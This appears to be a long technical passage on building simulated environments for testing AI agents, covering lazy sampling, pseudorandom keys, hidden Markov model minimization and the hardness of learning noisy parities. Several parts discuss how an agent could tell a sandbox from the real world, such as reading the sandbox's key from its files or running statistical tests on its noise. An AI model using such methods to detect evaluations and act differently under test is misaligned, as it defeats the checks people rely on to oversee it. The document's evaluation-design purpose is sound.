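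P(o₁o₂…o_T | a₁a₂…a_T) = P(o₁ | a₁) · P(o₂ | a₁o₁, a₂) ··· P(o_T | a₁o₁…a_{T−1}o_{T−1}, a_T).

This is the definition of conditional probability, applied T times. The sandbox draws each observation with the probability given by its factor on the right, so every string of observations has the correct probability for every string of actions. The match therefore holds under every policy, and d is zero.

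When the sandbox makes its last draw, it has to store at most T − 1 pairs. There are 1 + N + … + N^(T−1) transcripts of that length or shorter, which is less than N^T, so T·log₂ N bits are enough to tell them apart.

The bound even covers sources such as the probability clock, which has no finite HMM. It doesn't count the program that contains the probabilities, or the time needed to draw from them. If the draws are only approximately right, the errors add up as in the previous section. This is a concern for simulated software tools in which a language model guesses each reply.

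Each query to the table adds a 100-bit address and a 1-bit answer to the transcript, so 1,000 queries take 101,000 bits. If the agent asks for an address that is already in the transcript, the sandbox repeats the old answer. Otherwise it tosses a coin, which gives the correct conditional distribution because a new entry is independent of all the others. The sandbox never has to generate the entries that the agent doesn't ask for.

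The sandbox can save about 8,500 bits by not storing the order of the queries, which has no effect on future answers. But if the agent reads 500 entries and then reads the same 500 again, an exact sandbox must still hold 500 answers at the halfway point.

### Answers that constrain one another

Tossing coins works only because the entries are independent. It can fail for a randomly coloured map in which neighbouring regions always differ and all valid colourings are equally likely. Suppose three regions A, B and C lie in a row, and the only colours are red and blue. The agent asks about A and learns that it is red. If it then asks about C and the sandbox tosses a coin, C may come out blue, which leaves no colour for B. Given that A is red, C should be red with probability 1.

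With three colours the sandbox can't get stuck on this map, but drawing C's colour uniformly is still wrong. If A is red, C can be red in two ways (B is blue or green), but blue in only one way (B is green) and green in only one way (B is blue). The chance that C is red is therefore 1/2, not 1/3.

In general, the sandbox has to take into account all the ways of completing the map. It probably can't do this quickly for large maps with three colours. An agent that asked a fast sandbox about every region in turn would quickly get a valid colouring of the whole map, which is NP-hard to find even for maps on a flat sheet. So even though the transcript is short, the next observation may take longer to compute than the test can last.

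A network with fixed degrees has the same difficulty. If each of four accounts has exactly one contact and the first two are linked, the other two must be linked as well. In a network of 2¹⁰⁰ accounts with three contacts each, every answer slightly changes the odds for all the accounts the agent hasn't seen.

Some constraints are manageable even when each one involves a huge number of table entries. Suppose the agent can ask whether the number of 1s is odd or even among all entries whose addresses match a pattern. With two-bit addresses, the answer might be "odd" for addresses that begin with 0, "even" for those that begin with 1, and "odd" for those that end in 0. The first two answers make the total odd, so the answer for addresses that end in 1 must be "even". With 100-bit addresses, a single question can cover 2¹⁰⁰ entries, so the sandbox can't compare the questions entry by entry. But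 Bogdanov and Wee, in *A stateful implementation of a random function supporting parity queries over hypercubes*, found a polynomial-time test for whether a new answer follows from earlier ones. The sandbox calculates the answer if it does and tosses a coin if it doesn't.

A random colouring of a map is easier to generate on request when there are extra colours. *Local Access to Huge Random Objects through Partial Sampling* (Biswas, Rubinfeld and Yodpinyanee, 2017) starts from a standard way of drawing a random colouring, which makes a long series of random proposals to recolour single regions and rejects any that would clash with a neighbour. To find one region's final colour, the paper's program works backwards from the last proposal for that region. It checks whether a neighbour had the proposed colour at the time, which may require checking earlier proposals for the neighbours, and so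 on.

If there are at least nine times as many colours as any region has neighbours, clashes are rare enough to keep the search small. At exactly nine times, the work per query grows roughly as n^0.68 for a map of n regions and a fixed error. That is less work than reading the whole map, but for a billion regions n^0.68 alone is about 1.3 million. *Local Gibbs sampling beyond local uniformity* (2025) also works backwards through such a process, and gives conditions under which the returned colours have exactly the right distribution.

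### A short key in place of the record

The transcript grows with every query, and two copies of a sandbox can't give consistent answers unless they share it. A key chosen before the test can solve both problems if the observer is limited in some way.

A sandbox can limit the number of queries an agent makes. It can then choose a random polynomial of degree at most 999 over a finite field with 2¹⁰⁰ elements, and answer each query with the first bit of the polynomial's value at that address. Exactly one such polynomial passes through any 1,000 points with different addresses, so all combinations of 1,000 values are equally likely. Even an agent with unlimited computing power sees perfect coin flips for its first 1,000 queries. *Hardness Preserving Reductions via Cuckoo Hashing* describes families of functions with this kind of independence as the information-theoretic counterpart of pseudorandom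 functions, which rely instead on a limit on the observer's computing time.

In *How to Construct Random Functions*, Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali (1983) showed how to build pseudorandom functions from any one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to invert. No efficient program that chooses its own queries can tell the result from a table of coin flips. The construction uses a generator that stretches a short random string into one twice as long that still looks random. The sandbox applies the generator to its key and keeps the left or right half, depending on the first bit of the address. It then repeats the step on that half with the second bit, and so on. After 100 rounds it has reached one of 2¹⁰⁰ endpoints without computing the others. Bogdanov and Rosen survey this construction and later ones in *Pseudorandom Functions*.

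| Method | Bits stored | Who could notice within 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Whole table | 1.27 × 10³⁰ | nobody |
| Answers with their addresses | 101,000 | nobody |
| Random polynomial | 100,000 | nobody |
| Pseudorandom function | 128, for example | an agent that can break the function |

The last method matches the world very poorly by the measure used so far. For any 1,000 addresses, 128-bit keys can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible strings of answers. The probability that some key produces the observed answers is 1 in the sandbox and at most 2⁻⁸⁷² in the world, so d is almost exactly 1. An agent with unlimited computing power could try every key and be sure it was in the sandbox.

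An efficient agent can't do that check, so the builder can restrict d to events that an efficient program can recognise. The proof replaces the rounds of the construction with true randomness, one round at a time. It shows that over 1,000 queries to this table, the restricted d is at most 100,000 times the best advantage that a program of similar speed has against the generator. The same kind of limit on behaviour still holds if the agent is efficient and the evaluator can quickly check whether it deleted a file. The chance of deletion is then almost the same with the key as with the real table.

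This protection fails if the agent finds the key, for example by reading the sandbox's files. It can also fail if the builder underestimates the agent's computing power. Ball, Ducros and colleagues (2025) limit the number of queries separately from the running time, which suits a test with a fixed number of steps. They propose a function so simple that a known attack would break it if the agent could make enough queries.

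### Imitating huge objects

*On the Implementation of Huge Random Objects* (Goldreich, Goldwasser and Nussboim, 2010) develops a general theory of such replacements. A specification is a program, however slow, that samples a whole object and answers queries about it. An implementation is a fast program that imitates the specification. It is perfect if its answers have exactly the right distribution, and close if an observer who makes polynomially many queries has only a negligible chance of telling it from the specification. A pseudo-implementation has to be this hard to distinguish only for observers that are also efficient.

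If one-way functions exist, any pseudo-implementation that relies on a huge random table can provably use a short key instead. A builder can therefore design the sandbox as if such tables were available, then replace them with the key at the end.

Their method for networks with fixed degrees avoids conditional sampling altogether. The sandbox uses one fixed network with three contacts per account, which it can calculate from a formula, and hides it by shuffling the account names with a random permutation. When the agent asks for an account's contacts, the sandbox translates the name, looks up the three neighbours and translates them back. If the fixed network has no short cycles, the agent sees only branching paths, as it almost always would in a truly random network of that size. Its advantage after q queries is at most a constant times

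q² / 2^((g−1)/2),

where g is the length of the shortest cycle. For g = 101 and 1,000 queries, the fraction is about 10⁻⁹.

Goldreich and colleagues also ask for truthfulness, which means every object the implementation produces is one the specification could have produced. Suppose 2¹⁰⁰ customers must all have different 100-bit numbers. If the sandbox assigns the numbers by a random function, an agent that looks up 1,000 customers finds a duplicate with probability of only about 4 × 10⁻²⁵, but the full database contains many duplicates. Truthfulness matters when someone else can exploit the violation, such as an opponent who knows the key. It is probably less important for a sandbox than in cryptography, unless the agent obtains the key or the grading relies on the numbers being unique.

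The kinds of question the agent may ask matter more. If it can also ask which customer has a given number, the random function provides no quick way to find out. Goldreich and colleagues point to permutations by Luby and Rackoff that can be computed quickly in both directions. They also implement a table in which the agent can look up how many 1s lie in any interval. They do this by splitting totals at random. If four entries contain two 1s, the left pair gets none, one or two of them with probabilities 1/6, 4/6 and 1/6. Repeated splits get from the whole table's total to a single entry in 100 steps.

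Later work on local access aims to match the true distribution, with no fixed limit on the number of queries. Biswas and colleagues consider a random network of n accounts in which each pair is linked independently with probability p. Deciding whether two given accounts are linked takes one biased coin toss. But if n is 10¹² and p is one in a million, finding an account's next contact by going through the list takes about a million tosses. Their program instead draws the length of the gap directly, using the fact that the next m accounts contain no contact with probability (1 − p)^m. It must then ensure that later queries about the skipped accounts don't link them to this one. The time and memory needed per query grow only as powers of log n.

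They also handle a random path that moves up or down one unit at each step, never falls below zero and ends at zero, like the stock of a warehouse. Once the sandbox has fixed the stock at two moments, the path between them is independent of the path outside them. To find the stock at any time in between, the sandbox can randomly draw the stock at the midpoint of the interval, then repeat this on the half that contains the time it needs.

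Their map-colouring program keeps no record. Copies with the same random bits give the same answers whatever the order of the queries, so several agents could explore one world on separate machines. *Beyond Worst Case Local Computation Algorithms* (2024) calls such a generator memoryless. Memory may still help in some cases, and Bogdanov and Wee suspect that their parity table cannot be generated exactly without it.

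A builder usually wants to imitate one existing world that nobody has fully read, such as the web, rather than a random one with known probabilities. In *Generative Models of Huge Objects*, Hu, Livni-Navon and Reingold (2023) study how to learn such an imitation from samples. In their simplest case, the object assigns 0 or 1 to every possible input. The model learns, for each input, the probability that its value is 1, and draws the values independently. Matching the exact number of 1s as well requires coordinating the values across the whole object, which takes a more complicated method. The observer here sees the value at one randomly chosen input, whereas an agent in a sandbox chooses where to look and so can be much harder to deceive.

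No such method works for every world, because some observations are easy to check but take a lot of computation to produce. A simulation with a small state can therefore still require a lot of computation.

### Bostrom's remark

Bostrom (2003) described a similar idea informally in *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?*. To simulate human experience, a computer would only have to ensure that the people inside "don't notice any irregularities". It could omit the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior, store distant stars in compressed form, and fill in what an electron microscope shows when somebody looks through it.

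The transcript bound supports a stronger form of the claim about unobserved things than Bostrom needs. If the simulator draws every observation from the correct conditional distribution, even a perfect reasoner cannot use its observations to tell the simulation from the full world.

Filling in details as needed is harder than it sounds because later observations must agree with earlier ones. Bostrom adds that people looking through the microscope usually can't check whether the image fits the unobserved parts of the microscopic world. But they may observe those parts later. If the image shows a crack in a bolt, an X-ray next week must show the same crack, and the bolt should break sooner under load. The simulator has to keep a record of the crack for as long as anyone might check it and compute how it affects everything else they might measure.

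Bostrom's standard also depends on the observer. The passage concerns people "interacting in normal human ways" with their surroundings, who would not notice if the noise in their instruments came from a poor random number generator. An AI agent might notice this if it ran statistical tests on the same readings.

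## Finite sources whose smallest equivalent is hard to compute

Suppose the builder knows the world completely, as a finite chain whose probabilities are all rational. For deterministic machines and quasi-HMMs, a computer can quickly find the smallest one that sends the agent the same observations. Finding the smallest HMM is NP-hard, and that HMM may need irrational probabilities even if the original has none.

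A short weather log separates the classes. Its first entry is a forecast of north-east, south-east, south-west or north-west wind, each with probability 1/4. Its second entry is the measured wind, which comes from one of the two compass points next to the forecast. Every later entry is "end".

| Forecast | North | East | South | West |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North-east | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| South-east | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
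| South-west | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| North-west | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

The obvious machine has six states: a start, one for each forecast, and an end. It is a Mealy model, which computer scientists call a labelled Markov chain.

### Machines that are easy to minimize

A deterministic machine is minimal if it can reach all its states and no two of them behave alike, so the repeated splitting that reduced the one-bit disk always finds the smallest equivalent machine.

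This rule fails for machines that use chance. *Stability and Complexity of Minimising Probabilistic Automata* (Kiefer and Wachter, 2014) studies machines that read a string of inputs and accept it with some probability. In one six-state example, one state behaves like an equal mixture of two others, so the builder can delete it and redirect its incoming transitions to those two. None of the five remaining states is a mixture of the others, yet an equivalent automaton with four states exists.

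Kiefer and Wachter minimize quasi-HMMs with two passes of linear algebra. The forward pass multiplies the starting vector by the symbol matrices and keeps each new vector only if it is linearly independent of those already kept. The backward pass does the same in reverse, starting with a column of ones, and each column it produces gives the probability of some future from each state. A machine with n states can have at most n independent vectors, so both passes finish after a number of operations proportional to n³ times the number of symbols. The number of dimensions left after both passes equals the rank of the Hankel matrix.

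In the weather log, the forward pass keeps six dimensions and the backward pass only five. The rows for north-east and south-west have the same sum as the rows for south-east and north-west, so one state is redundant. A quasi-HMM can delete the north-west state. When the forecast is north-west, it moves to north-east and south-west with weight 1/4 each, and to south-east with weight −1/4. The weights for an east or south wind then cancel, and north and west each get the correct weight of 1/8.

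Rounding errors can ruin this calculation. Kiefer and Wachter minimized a 190-state automaton with a simple version of the algorithm, and for one string the resulting probability was wrong by about 10³⁶. A more careful version had an error of about 10⁻⁷. It treats vectors as dependent if they are within a chosen tolerance, so a builder can raise the tolerance to get a smaller, approximate model.

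The same linear algebra tests whether two machines are equivalent, and Tzeng showed in 1992 that this takes only polynomial time. The test runs both machines on the same strings, joins their two state vectors into one after each string, and keeps the joined vectors that are linearly independent. The machines are equivalent exactly when they give the same probability on every vector kept. For the weather log and its five-state quasi-HMM, the test keeps at most 11 vectors.

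### Why the log needs six hidden states

No HMM with five states produces the weather log. The start and end states must differ from each other and from the middle states, which come between the two entries, because they emit different symbols. After each forecast, the HMM must be able to reach a middle state that can produce the clockwise neighbour: east after north-east, south after south-east, west after south-west and north after north-west. Two forecasts can't share one of these states, because the wrong wind could then follow one of them. For example, a state shared by north-east and south-east could produce a south wind after a north-east forecast. So there are at least four middle states, and at least six states in total.

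In matrix terms, the table has rank 3 and non-negative rank 4. It is the product of two non-negative tables, one with the chance of each middle state given the forecast and one with the chance of each wind given the middle state. The two ranks can't differ when the rank is below 3. *Nonnegative Factorization and The Maximum Edge Biclique Problem* (2008) credits Thomas with the proof for rank 2.

The gap depends on how reliable the forecast is. Suppose the log follows the table with probability s and otherwise shows one of the four winds at random. The chances of north and south still add up to 1/2, as do those of east and west, so each forecast is a point in a square whose coordinates are twice the chance of north and twice the chance of east. The four forecasts form a smaller square of side s around the centre. Three middle states are enough exactly when a triangle fits between the two squares.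 The triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, u) and (u, 1) fits if

s ≤ u ≤ (1 − s)/(1 + s),

which is possible for s up to √2 − 1, or about 0.414. Above that no triangle fits. A log with s = 0.40 therefore needs five states and one with s = 0.42 needs six, while the smallest quasi-HMM has order five in both cases.

### From small tables to hard problems

Chistikov, Kiefer and colleagues (2017), in *On Rationality of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, turn any non-negative matrix into a chain whose first symbol selects a column at random, whose second selects a row with the probability given in that column, and whose final symbol repeats for ever. The number of states in the smallest equivalent chain is the matrix's non-negative rank plus two. A program that minimized chains quickly would therefore also compute non-negative ranks quickly.

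For other sources, as with positive realizations, the non-negative rank is only a lower bound on the number of states. Cybenko and Crespi (2008), in *Learning Hidden Markov Models using Non-Negative Matrix Factorization*, equate the two under ideal conditions but also report a table with an exact factorization that doesn't correspond to any HMM. The weather log avoids this problem because it has to carry information across only the gap between its two entries.

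Vavasis (2007), in *On the complexity of nonnegative matrix factorization*, proved that it is NP-hard even to decide whether a matrix's non-negative rank equals its ordinary rank. The proof turns this problem into a higher-dimensional version of the triangle puzzle, where a simplex (a triangle, a tetrahedron and so on) must contain a set of points while staying inside a surrounding body. Kiefer and Wachter give a separate proof for probabilistic automata. In their version, a body with a given number of corners must contain some points while staying inside a high-dimensional cube. They encode a logical formula in the points so that such a body exists exactly when some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula.

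NP-hardness is only a lower bound on the difficulty. Shitov (2016) established the exact difficulty in *A universality theorem for nonnegative matrix factorizations*, proving that computing the non-negative rank is complete for the existential theory of the reals, the same class that Liu found for positive realizations. Shitov starts from matrices with some unknown entries. A block with rows (v, u₁) and (u₂, 1) has rank one only if v = u₁u₂, so such blocks can express multiplication. Other blocks express addition, and together they can encode any polynomial equation. Shitov then replaces each unknown with extra rows and columns of known numbers, which raises the non-negative rank by a fixed amount.

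Minimizing a chain is therefore at least this hard. It is also no harder, because Kiefer and Wachter express "an equivalent automaton with k states exists" as a short system of polynomial equations and inequalities, and their method works for chains too. The problem is decidable with a polynomial amount of memory, though perhaps not in a reasonable time.

The difficulty comes from large numbers of states. *Computing a Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2011) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for exact factorization at any fixed inner size. Finding an equivalent chain also takes polynomial time if the number of states and the alphabet are both fixed, because the number of unknown probabilities is then fixed.

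In practice, a builder can often confirm that a chain is already minimal by computing the rank of its Hankel matrix, because this rank is k for almost all HMMs with k states. The hard cases are those, like the weather log, where the rank is lower than the number of states.

A builder with estimated probabilities needs the best approximate factorization instead of an exact one. Vandaele (2026), in *Strong NP-Hardness of Rank-2 Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, proves that finding the factorization with the smallest total squared error is NP-hard even for inner size two. This had been an open problem. The standard algorithms improve a first guess step by step and may stop before reaching the best answer.

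### A rational chain with an irrational minimum

Because the equivalence test is fast, it can be used to check a proposed smaller chain. That would put minimization in NP, provided the smaller chain's probabilities are fractions of reasonable length. In 1993 Cohen and Rothblum asked the corresponding question about matrices, whether a matrix of fractions always has a smallest non-negative factorization made of fractions.

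Chistikov and colleagues showed that it doesn't. Their matrix has 6 rows, 11 columns and rank 4. Its non-negative rank is 5 if the factors may contain any real numbers and 6 if they may contain only fractions. The corresponding chain has 13 states, a fixed starting state and rational probabilities:

| Machine with the same output | Order |
|---|---|
| Original chain | 13 |
| Smallest HMM with rational probabilities | 8 |
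| Smallest HMM | 7 |
| Smallest quasi-HMM | 6 |

Every equivalent HMM with seven states has at least one irrational probability.

The proof is a three-dimensional version of the triangle puzzle. Each column of the matrix is a point inside a body with six faces, and five corners must enclose all the points. Three of the points lie on one face and three on a neighbouring face. In the main case, each of these two faces contains a triangle of corners. There are only five corners, so the triangles must share one, which lies on the edge where the faces meet. Its position along that edge is λ.

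Chistikov, Kiefer and colleagues (2016), in *On Restricted Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, work out where the shared corner can be. Start at λ and draw a line that just touches an inner point and continues to the boundary of the face. Turn there, and repeat with the second and third points. In the relevant range of λ, the path returns to the edge at

(52λ − 30)/(15λ − 8),

and a triangle exists only if this is at least λ. Setting the two equal gives λ² − 4λ + 2 = 0, so the first face requires λ ≥ 2 − √2. The second face requires λ ≤ 2 − √2. The shared corner must therefore be at exactly 2 − √2, and the factorization contains √2.

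A single face with rational points cannot force an irrational solution, because its condition is a quadratic inequality with rational coefficients. The solutions either fill an interval, which contains rational numbers, or consist of one point, which is a double root and therefore rational. In three dimensions, two conditions can force an irrational solution by limiting the corner's position from opposite sides.

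The six points don't exclude every alternative, because the middle states may lie outside the space the points span. Chistikov and colleagues exclude these cases by adding five more columns, rational points very close to the five required corners.

Shitov independently found a rational matrix with the same property and extended the result beyond √2. For any two different fields of real algebraic numbers, some rational matrix has a different non-negative rank over each.

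The irrationality hardly matters for a sandbox. Storing the current state takes three bits whether the chain has seven states or eight, and rounding the probabilities in the seven-state chain to 50 binary places keeps the total variation distance d from the original below 10⁻¹³ over the whole run. The result matters for the theory because it rules out the simplest way of proving that minimization is in NP. By Shitov's theorem, any other proof would also show that the whole existential theory of the reals is in NP.

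Finding the smallest chain with rational probabilities may be even harder. Chistikov and colleagues reduce the rational version of the matrix problem to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a rational solution, and in 2017 nobody knew whether any algorithm could decide this. They also left open whether a matrix of rank 3 can require irrational factors. Any such matrix would have non-negative rank at least 4.

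Chistikov and colleagues prove that if the two visible symbols always determine which middle state the chain passed through, a smallest factorization never requires irrational numbers. They also prove that finding its size is NP-complete.

### When a smaller machine needs more dimensions

A builder who tries to save work by searching only HMMs with the same rank as the original can miss the smallest one. One chain covers another if it can reproduce the other's output from every starting distribution. In 1971 Paz asked whether a chain that has a smaller covering chain always has a smaller one of the same rank. A 1974 paper claimed that it does, but Chistikov and colleagues found a counterexample based on a cube.

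In their chain, the first symbol names one of the cube's eight corners and the second names one of the three faces that meet at that corner. With one state for each corner, a start and an end, the chain has ten states. A smaller chain fixes the face at the first step and stores it until the second, so it needs only six middle states, one for each face, and eight states in all. But its rank is higher, and any covering chain with the original rank needs all ten states.

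### Incomplete and unlimited descriptions

So far the builder has had the whole chain. When the builder has only a list of exact probabilities for certain tests, the choice of which tests to combine also affects the size of the machine. *Local Optimality Does Not Compose* (Zhao, 2026) gives a small example in which some tests check which of two starting points the machine had and others check whether it has received a certain command. Two states are enough for each set of tests, but a machine that passes all of them needs four. In the general construction, the separate machines need at most k states each, and the shared one needs k(L + 1) because it must also count up to L commands.

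Zhao considers the problem of deciding whether a probabilistic automaton with a given number of states can fit such a list exactly, and proves that it is again complete for the existential theory of the reals. If the builder only needs to distinguish an exact fit from an error above a modest threshold, the problem drops to the level of NP, because an automaton with rounded probabilities can then serve as the proof.

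Quasi-HMMs are also harder to find from an incomplete list. Zhao reports that for their general form, with rational weights, the problem is equivalent to solving polynomial equations in rational numbers. *Minimisation of Multiplicity Tree Automata* (2014) describes the decidability of solving such equations as a longstanding open question.

Sontag's 1975 theorem, mentioned earlier in the mail server example, applies when the builder has a description of a process but no finite machine for it. A simple construction shows why no algorithm can then decide whether a finite quasi-HMM exists, at least when the description is a program that calculates the probability of any string. For any computer program, we can define a source that emits *a* at every step until the program stops, and after that emits *b* at steps whose number is a perfect square and *a* at all others. Running the program for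 *n* steps is enough to calculate the probability of any string of *n* symbols.

If the program never stops, the source emits only a's and has order one. If it stops, the source emits b's with ever longer gaps between them, so each history from then on has a different future and the Hankel matrix has infinite rank. An algorithm that recognised finite rank could therefore decide whether any given program stops, which Turing proved impossible. A finite chain of n states avoids this problem because its rank is at most n and the two passes compute it.

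| What the builder has | Quantity to find | Complexity | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic machine | Fewest states | Polynomial time | Kiefer and Wachter |
| HMM or quasi-HMM | Lowest order of a quasi-HMM | Polynomial time | Kiefer and Wachter |
| Non-negative matrix | Non-negative rank | Complete for the existential theory of the reals | Shitov |
| HMM (labelled Markov chain) | Fewest states of an HMM | Complete for the existential theory of the reals | Chistikov and colleagues, with Shitov and Kiefer and Wachter |
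| HMM (labelled Markov chain) | Fewest states with rational probabilities | NP-hard; no known algorithm in 2017 | Chistikov and colleagues |
| Finite list of exact test probabilities | Fewest states of a probabilistic automaton | Complete for the existential theory of the reals | Zhao |
| General description of a process | Whether any finite quasi-HMM exists | Undecidable | Sontag, cited by Huang and colleagues |

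## A dependency hidden by a long delay: when data cannot settle the size

In the last section the builder had a complete description of the source. More often the builder has only records, such as the logs of a service whose code nobody can inspect. Records can establish a lower bound on the number of states the source needs, but never an upper bound without further assumptions.

### A check bit after 500 coin flips

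Suppose a machine endlessly logs frames of 501 symbols, each made up of 500 random bits followed by a check bit. The check bit is 1 if an odd number of the bits in a fixed subset of the 500 positions are 1, and 0 otherwise, except that one check bit in ten is wrong at random. The builder doesn't know which positions are in the subset. Huang and colleagues use a source of this kind as their example of a hard case.

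In a small version, each frame has three random bits followed by a check bit that depends on the first and third. The frame 0000 has probability 0.1125 and the frame 0001 has probability 0.0125, whereas fair coin flips would give each 0.0625. But every three-symbol string has probability 1/8, wherever in the log it starts. A string that short can't contain both the check bit and the first bit of its frame. Since the first bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the check bit also looks random without it.

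The same happens in the large version if the subset includes the first position. Every string of n symbols has probability 1/2ⁿ for n up to 500, so a Hankel matrix built from these strings has rank one. The builder concludes that a one-state machine that flips a fair coin is enough.

The smallest quasi-HMM has order 1,001. There is also an HMM with 1,001 states. It has one state for the start of a frame and two after each random bit, which record whether the number of relevant 1s so far is even or odd. (This is a Mealy model; a Moore model may need up to 2,000 states.) Huang and colleagues' numerical test shows that strings of 23 symbols are enough for almost all HMMs with 2,000 states and two symbols. This source is an exception and needs strings of at least 501 symbols. There are about 10¹⁵⁰ strings of that length, so no log is long enough to fill the table.

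The coin-flipping sandbox is a poor match even over a single frame. The total variation distance d is 0.4, and an agent that knows the subset can correctly identify which machine it faces 70% of the time. Yet a fair coin is an almost optimal prediction of the next symbol. Knowing the subset would reduce uncertainty by only about 0.001 bits per symbol on average, because it helps with one symbol in 501.

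### Enough information, too much computation

The only unknown is the subset, so the builder doesn't have to fill the table. If the check bits were never wrong, each frame would give a linear equation for the subset, and a computer could quickly solve the equations from slightly more than 500 frames. Errors ruin this method because a single wrong check bit usually spoils the solution, and the chance that 500 chosen frames are all correct is 0.9⁵⁰⁰, or about 10⁻²³. If each frame had only 100 random bits, the builder could keep trying different sets of frames and would succeed after about 38,000 attempts.

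The difficulty is the amount of computation, not a shortage of data. Each frame carries at most 0.53 bits of information about the subset, so the builder needs at least 940 frames, and 1,600 would almost surely be enough for a program that compared every possible subset with the log. But there are about 10¹⁵⁰ subsets, too many to check. *Algorithmic Polarization for Hidden Markov Models* (2018) describes the general problem, called learning parity with noise, in which a number of samples proportional to the number of bits determines the subset, but no known algorithm finds it in polynomial time.

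In Huang and colleagues' diagram, the parity leaves out only one unknown position, which a program could find by trying each in turn. Kearns, Mansour and colleagues (1994) give the hard version in *On the Learnability of Discrete Distributions*, where the parity can cover any subset of the positions. They distinguish an evaluator, which calculates the probability of a given string, from a generator, which produces strings with the right probabilities. They prove that if learning parity with noise is hard, no efficient algorithm can learn an accurate evaluator for all sources of this kind. Such an evaluator would reveal the correct check bit for any 500 bits, because the string ending in the correct bit would have the higher probability.

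A sandbox needs only a generator, and Kearns and colleagues leave open whether an efficient algorithm could learn one for these sources. Their proof that learning a generator is hard covers only a much more powerful class, the sources that polynomial-size circuits can produce, and it assumes that one-way functions exist. They also describe a source that is easy to imitate but hard to evaluate. Each of its records is a number with the result of a biased coin flip hidden in it. The builder can't read the result, but multiplying a recorded number by a random square gives a new number with the same hidden result. The sandbox can therefore reproduce the bias without the builder knowing it.

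This workaround fails if the agent supplies the 500 bits and the machine replies with the check bit, because the sandbox then has to compute the parity of bits it didn't choose. *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (2026) derives a hardness result for this kind of task, in which a learned generator must sample a final bit after a given prompt.

No one has proved that learning parity with noise is hard. *Prediction from compression for models with infinite memory* (2024) states a strong form of the conjecture, that even telling a noisy parity on k bits from pure noise takes time that grows like 2^(k/log k), up to a constant in the exponent. *Beyond LWE* (2026) describes a proof that ties the problem to the worst case of a problem about error-correcting codes. But the proof applies only at noise rates very close to one half, and the coding problem is itself only mildly hard. The main evidence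 for hardness is therefore that nobody has found a fast method. Such evidence can be overturned, as it was for a related assumption when Anthropic found a theoretical attack on lattice-based encryption (NPR, *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026).

If the conjecture is true, an efficient agent that only watches the coin-flipping sandbox and doesn't know the subset can't detect the missing dependency either. The sandbox with a short secret key has the same protection, and both lose it if the agent has read the machine's manual.

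Mossel and Roch (2006), in *Learning nonsingular phylogenies and hidden Markov models*, trace the difficulty to transition matrices whose determinant is zero but whose rank is more than one. In their version of the parity source, each step has four hidden states, one for each combination of the latest bit and the parity so far. The next state depends on the parity but not on the latest bit, so the matrix has rank two. The paper gives a polynomial-time algorithm for HMMs in which every determinant, and the probability of every state, stays above an inverse power of the run length.

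They also show that determinants that are only nonzero don't help. If the hidden state of the parity source has a tiny probability of staying put at each step, the determinants become nonzero. But with 500 steps and a probability of 8 × 10⁻⁹ per step, the change affects only about one run in 250,000, so 10,000 runs will contain no trace of it at least 96% of the time.

### A rare branch of any size

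The same reasoning gives a general obstacle that doesn't depend on any conjecture about computation. Take a source that flips fair coins. Now let a second source do the same, except that with probability e it starts instead in some other machine with K states. For any event E, the probabilities under the two sources differ by

e·(P(E in the other machine) − P(E for coin flips)),

which lies between −e and e. The total variation distance is therefore at most e, whatever the size of K.

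The larger machine can make the second source as complex as we like. The second source's Hankel matrix is (1 − e) times the coin flips' matrix plus e times the machine's matrix. The coin flips' matrix has rank one, so if the machine's has rank r, the mixture has rank at least r − 1. Any HMM that reproduces the second source exactly needs at least r − 1 states, while the first source needs one.

Over N independent runs, the chance that none of them enters the branch is (1 − e)ᴺ. If none does, the records are ordinary coin flips and contain no information about the branch. For e = 1/10,000 the chances are:

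| Independent runs | Chance that no run enters the branch |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.905 |
| 10,000 | 0.368 |
| 30,000 | 0.050 |
| 100,000 | 0.00005 |

A builder who can afford 100,000 runs will almost surely see this branch, but another could have probability one in a billion. (For a single long run, let the source enter the branch with a small probability at each step and return later. The argument is the same.)

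Suppose a method reads N runs and reports an upper limit on the number of states, and that limit is correct at least 95% of the time for every source. For any number U, there is a branching source that needs more than U states, and on that source the method can report U or less at most 5% of the time. The source's records differ from those of a fair coin with probability at most Ne, so on the fair coin the method can report U or less with probability at most 0.05 + Ne. Since e can be as small as we like, that probability is at most 0.05 for every U. The method must therefore report "no upper limit" at least 95% of the time even when the source is a fair coin.

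Lower limits on the number of states are possible because a small enough change to a source can add states but can't remove any. If a source needs three states, every source close enough to it also needs at least three. Donoho (1988), in *One-Sided Inference about Functionals of a Density*, uses this property to construct a lower limit for quantities such as the number of peaks in a distribution or the number of terms in a model. He collects all distributions compatible with the data at, say, 95% confidence and reports the smallest count among them. Mao and Lindsay find the same asymmetry for the number of classes in a population, where upper confidence limits are often infinite.

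For the mail server, 2,500 independent pairs of replies typically give a 95% interval from 0.012 to 0.028 for the covariance that reveals the second state. The interval excludes zero, so the builder can report at least two states. But however narrow the interval is, it can't rule out a third state that changes the covariance by less than the interval's width.

### What order estimators promise

Statisticians do have methods for estimating the order of an HMM, and some of them provably converge to the right answer. The usual approach is penalized likelihood. A program fits an HMM of each order, measures how probable the fitted model makes the data, and subtracts a penalty for the number of parameters. The best-known version, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), chooses the order k that minimizes

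−2·(log-likelihood of the best k-state model) + pₖ·log n,

where pₖ is the number of free parameters and n the number of observations. An HMM with two symbols has one free parameter if it has one state and four if it has two. For the mail server, the second state pays for its three extra parameters after roughly two or three thousand replies.

The theory behind such criteria is harder for HMMs than for most models. *About the posterior distribution in hidden Markov models* recounts that even when one state is correct, adding a second can improve the fit by an amount that grows without limit as data accumulate. It was therefore unclear whether BIC finds the right order, and the first proofs of convergence used heavier penalties than BIC's. Gassiat and Boucheron (2003), in *Optimal error exponents in hidden Markov models order estimation*, proved convergence for finite alphabets without any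 prior limit on the order. Chambaz, Garivier and Gassiat proved the same for Gaussian and Poisson observations.

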